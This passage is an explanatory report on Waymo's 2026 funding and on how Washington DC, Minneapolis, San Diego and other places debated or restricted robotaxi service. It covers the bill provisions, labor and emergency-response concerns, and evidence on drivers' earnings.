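Investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion. In October the company borrowed $5 billion, its first debt financing, from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. According to DiMauro, Waymo plans to use the loan to expand its fleet. Hong observes that Waymo is relying more on outside money just as Alphabet's shareholders have become less tolerant of heavy spending.

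Alphabet does not publish separate results for Waymo, but includes it in a division called Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Alphabet can absorb this for now, since its operating income for the quarter was $40.6 billion after that loss.

But Other Bets also includes the delivery drone company Wing, the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs and an internet business, so Waymo's own loss could be considerably smaller. The division's revenue is also a poor guide to Waymo's. It rose by only 8% in a year when Waymo's California rides rose by 53%, so either Waymo earned much less per ride or revenue from the other businesses fell.

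## Local reactions and refusals in 2026

Despite its new cars and funding, Waymo could not launch in Washington, DC, because no law there allows driverless taxis. Other cities tried to restrict the service or asked for more safeguards, but few had as much power to keep it out.

### Washington, DC

In March 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it would be ready for riders in Washington, D.C., in 2026. It acknowledged that it still had to work with policymakers on rules for driving without a human at the wheel. The District is not part of any state, so its own council decides whether to allow driverless cars.

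Washington, D.C. lets companies test self-driving cars only with a test operator in the vehicle. In early 2025, Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, introduced the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Requirement Congressional Review Emergency Amendment Act of 2025* (2025) to prohibit driverless testing without a permit. The District Department of Transportation was supposed to create that permit but had not by May 2026. Waymo therefore could not let its own employees ride without a test operator, a step it takes in other cities before opening to the public.

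By December 2025 Waymo had been mapping and testing in Washington for more than a year. Allen was holding a bill to legalize driverless cars in his committee until DDOT published a safety study, which it had promised for that autumn, according to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025). In April 2026 the full study was still months away, according to Axios' *D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer* (2026). DDOT's researchers had interviewed transportation departments in four cities and found no established best practice for regulating the cars. Waymo was lobbying harder at city hall and wanted Mayor Muriel Bowser to issue permits for the next stage of testing.

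Allen went ahead on May 1, introducing the D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) with his colleagues Brooke Pinto and Matthew Frumin. He did not want Washington to be the last city to allow robotaxis, though he did not think it needed to be the first, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026).

The bill gave DDOT 60 days to issue a driverless testing permit and another 120 days to issue a commercial one. Even if the bill had taken effect on July 13, the day of the first hearing, those 180 days would have run into January 2027, too late for Waymo's 2026 date.

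The July hearing lasted ten hours. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that unions and rideshare drivers opposed the bill over concerns about safety and the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. Companies and business groups mostly supported it but disliked the fees, the limit of 200 cars per company and a ban on paid rides until 2028. Allen also asked Waymo about privacy, because some residents feared that the cars could see through their clothes. Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis* (2026) reports that a Waymo director said they could not.

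Some groups outside the industry liked the bill's caution. The Washington Area Bicyclist Association praised its approach to safety, congestion and empty driving in testimony (WABA, 2026). The Coalition for Smarter Growth's *Support for the B26-0684* (2026) also backed the bill. The local Sierra Club saw potential benefits but wanted stronger protections for transit and privacy and against congestion, according to James's *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections* (2026).

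Allen proposed taxing the companies 15 cents for every mile, with or without a passenger, to discourage empty driving. But business and community groups preferred a fee per trip, which would not charge companies for empty miles. Those miles made up nearly half of Waymo's driving in California that summer.

### Concessions, and a vote two days later

On October 15 Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and the presumptive next mayor, opposed passing a robotaxi bill in 2026. Lewis George wrote that the city was "facing a jobs crisis" and that it would be irresponsible to rush when AI was expected to displace workers. The statement, reproduced in *JLG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), objects to the timing but does not reject robotaxis. It also says that the District should lead in welcoming new technology, but names no conditions for allowing the cars.

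Allen unveiled a revised bill on November 10. Among other changes, it would give rideshare drivers, and contractors who maintain robotaxis or their chargers, a right to organize and bargain collectively. Federal labor law generally gives independent contractors no such right. Rogers, who favors autonomous vehicles, writes in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (2026) that no other city had tried to combine this right with permission for robotaxis.

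| | Bill of May 2026 | Revision of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars allowed | 200 per company until 2028, then more with an approved plan | 200 per company and 800 in the city; more only through a new law |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| First permit fee | $5 million | $750 per car |
| Tax per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Testing before a company can apply | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles |
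| If DDOT misses its deadline | DDOT must explain the delay | The application is approved automatically |

Under the revision, a company with 200 cars would have paid $165,000 to start instead of $6 million. The tax would have fallen from about $1.22 a ride to 61 cents, based on the roughly 8.2 miles Waymo's California cars drove per ride in the third quarter of 2026, counting empty miles. In exchange, companies would have lost their route to a larger fleet. At roughly 20 rides per car per day, Waymo's average elsewhere, 200 cars would provide about 4,000 rides a day.

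After the city had covered its costs, half of the revenue would have gone to public transit. For the first three years, a quarter would have paid for retraining displaced drivers and another quarter for better transportation for people with disabilities. The city could also have limited the hours of remote operators and the number of cars each one handled.

Despite these changes, the bill failed in Allen's own committee on Thursday, November 12 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Activists and councilmembers disagreed mainly about job losses and public safety, according to Collins (2026) in The Washington Informer's *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*.

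The bill would have taken effect slowly, which weakens the argument about rushing. Rogers estimates that paid service would have been unlikely before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill in 2026. After passage, the bill would still have needed the mayor's signature, a 30-day congressional review and funding in a council budget. DDOT would then have had 225 days to open applications for commercial service. Drivers were therefore unlikely to lose work to paid robotaxis in 2027, whichever way the committee voted.

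Opponents still had a reason to settle the terms before the bill became law. The revised bill would have treated a late decision by DDOT as approval, and the department had already taken years over a testing permit. The law would also have left the next mayor less able to hold the service back.

Bills the council has not passed expire when its two-year term ends, around New Year. Supporters will have to introduce a new bill in 2027, under a new mayor. If it has the same deadlines, paid rides would probably start after 2028.

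### Minneapolis, San Diego and the East Coast

Minneapolis considered an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless rideshare vehicle. The monitor would need a driver's license and have to be paid at least the minimum wage. The ordinance was to take effect in October 2027, which supporters said would give the city time to study the cars. Councilmember Robin Wonsley argued that automation has a record of displacing workers, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

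A monitor would remove much of the financial reason for a driverless taxi. Waymo's California cars average about one ride an hour over a full day, so a monitor could add close to an hour's wages to the cost of each ride. A spokesperson for Mayor Jacob Frey said the mayor considered the ordinance "a back door ban". Waymo, which was testing in the area with people at the wheel, also said the ordinance went too far.

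The ordinance advanced on September 29 by 7 votes to 4, with two members absent, and the council scheduled the final vote for October 1. Passage looked likely, but Frey could veto the ordinance, and an override takes nine votes. Supporters would have needed to keep all seven of their votes and win over both absent members.

It was also unclear whether Minneapolis had the authority to pass such a rule. Minnesota legislators of both parties had agreed in the spring that the state should regulate the cars, but they disagreed about safety and the local economy, and no law passed. According to the Minnesota House, one committee rejected amendments on incident reporting, wheelchair access and other subjects at Representative Koznick's urging. Allen's bill in Washington had rules on both incident reporting and wheelchair access. Frey wanted the state to take the lead and warned that the ordinance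 would tempt the state to overrule the city.

San Diego's council had less power than either, because state agencies issue the permits in California. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reported the council's request on September 14, two weeks after Waymo's first public rides there. The council could press the state for changes but could not stop the service, which opened to everyone a month later.

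Boston and New York were still closed to robotaxi service in the summer of 2026. Fischer and Reinstein describe Washington's caution as part of an East Coast trend in which major cities had not authorized widespread service and policymakers worried about safety, jobs and congestion. Miami is an exception, as Waymo opened there to everyone in April. Florida limits its cities' power to regulate driverless cars, so the difference may have more to do with who makes the rules than with what residents think.

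Congress could take some of these decisions away from cities and states. In February 2026, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12-11 to advance the Self Drive Act, which would set federal rules and limit state and local ones. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no, but still expected a bipartisan law eventually, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). DDOT's researchers thought a service in Washington could help the industry make its case to Congress, which gives Waymo a reason beyond fares to operate there.

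### Emergency services

Robotaxis pose a practical problem for fire crews and police because there is no driver to wave out of the way. San Diego's council acted after months of news reports about driverless taxis impeding first responders. The same concern came up in Sacramento in July, a month before Waymo was expected there, according to CBS News' *Sacramento Waymo rollout expected next month as city prepares for driverless vehicles*. Federal oversight of the cars was also drawing new attention at the time. The news reports show that obstruction happens but not how often, since that would also require counting the emergencies in which the cars caused no trouble.

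A power cut is especially difficult because it can disable many cars at once. After the San Francisco outage of December 2025, Waymo promised to improve its emergency response protocols. When Allen introduced his bill, he cited the disabled cars and the school bus violations as reasons why some people doubted that the technology made roads safer.

Under the May version of that bill, a company would have needed a plan before getting a permit, explaining how emergency crews could reach its support staff, tow a car safely and tell whether the car was driving itself. The plan would also have had to describe how the cars detect and respond to emergency vehicles, and how police could retrieve data after a crash. Because the bill was for Washington, the plan would have had to cover motorcades and demonstrations too.

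A separate plan had to cover power cuts, extreme weather and mobile network failures. A network failure can cut a car off from remote assistance during an emergency. The November revision added a power for DDOT to stop a company's operations immediately if they posed an imminent threat to public safety.

### Drivers' work in Los Angeles

Waymo's opponents in Washington feared future job losses. Waymo has carried paying riders in Los Angeles since 2024, so drivers' earnings there offer some evidence. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported in October that Gridwise, which makes an app for gig drivers, found that ride-hailing drivers in the city had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

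This is what one would expect if Waymo were taking their customers. At California's September average of 24 rides per car per day, Waymo's roughly 900 cars in Los Angeles would give about 150,000 rides a week. Without Waymo, human drivers would have given some of those rides, but other passengers would have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home.

A fall in drivers' earnings after Waymo's arrival could have other causes. Uber and Lyft may have changed what they pay, more people may have started driving, or demand may have weakened for reasons unrelated to Waymo. The protests of June 2025 also disrupted travel in downtown Los Angeles. A better test would compare drivers in Los Angeles with drivers in similar cities without robotaxis, or compare neighborhoods inside Waymo's service area with those just outside it. If earnings fell by about the same amount in both groups, Waymo would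 be an unlikely cause.

Total earnings can also fall while hourly pay stays the same, as when a driver works 10% fewer hours and earns 10% less. A driver who wanted those hours still loses income, but the problem calls for a different remedy from falling pay rates. Allen's revised bill would have partly addressed both problems, with retraining for drivers who lost work and bargaining rights for those who stayed.

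### The case for letting the cars in

Waymo's main argument is that its cars are safer than human drivers. When it announced its Washington plans in March 2025, it had driven more than 50 million miles with no one at the wheel, and it said its collision and insurance data showed that it was already making a difference in the cities it served. But this was the company's account of its own record, and it then served only Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, which all have milder winters than Washington.

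Under Allen's May bill, DDOT could refuse a permit if it found that a company's cars posed a greater risk of injury or death than "a human driver of average competence". It could consider the company's record in other places, so the school bus cases in Austin might have counted against Waymo. An overall comparison with human drivers can hide such problems, because a car that crashes less often than people do may still handle one dangerous situation badly.

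Supporters also point to better access for older and disabled people. A robotaxi cannot turn away a blind passenger because of a guide dog, and Minnesota supporters say the cars would prevent discrimination by drivers. Allen's letter introducing the D.C. Council bill also lists access for people with disabilities as a benefit.

Wheelchair users may have to wait longer for robotaxis they can use. The November revision would have required companies to start adding wheelchair-accessible robotaxis by 2032, or 18 months after the city certified that one had entered commercial service elsewhere in the country, whichever came first. Accessible cars would have had to make up 20% of each fleet by 2034.

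Long waiting lists in Los Angeles and other cities showed that many people want to ride in Waymo's cars. The lists do not include the views of people who would share the road with the cars but never order one, and a city council has to answer to both groups.
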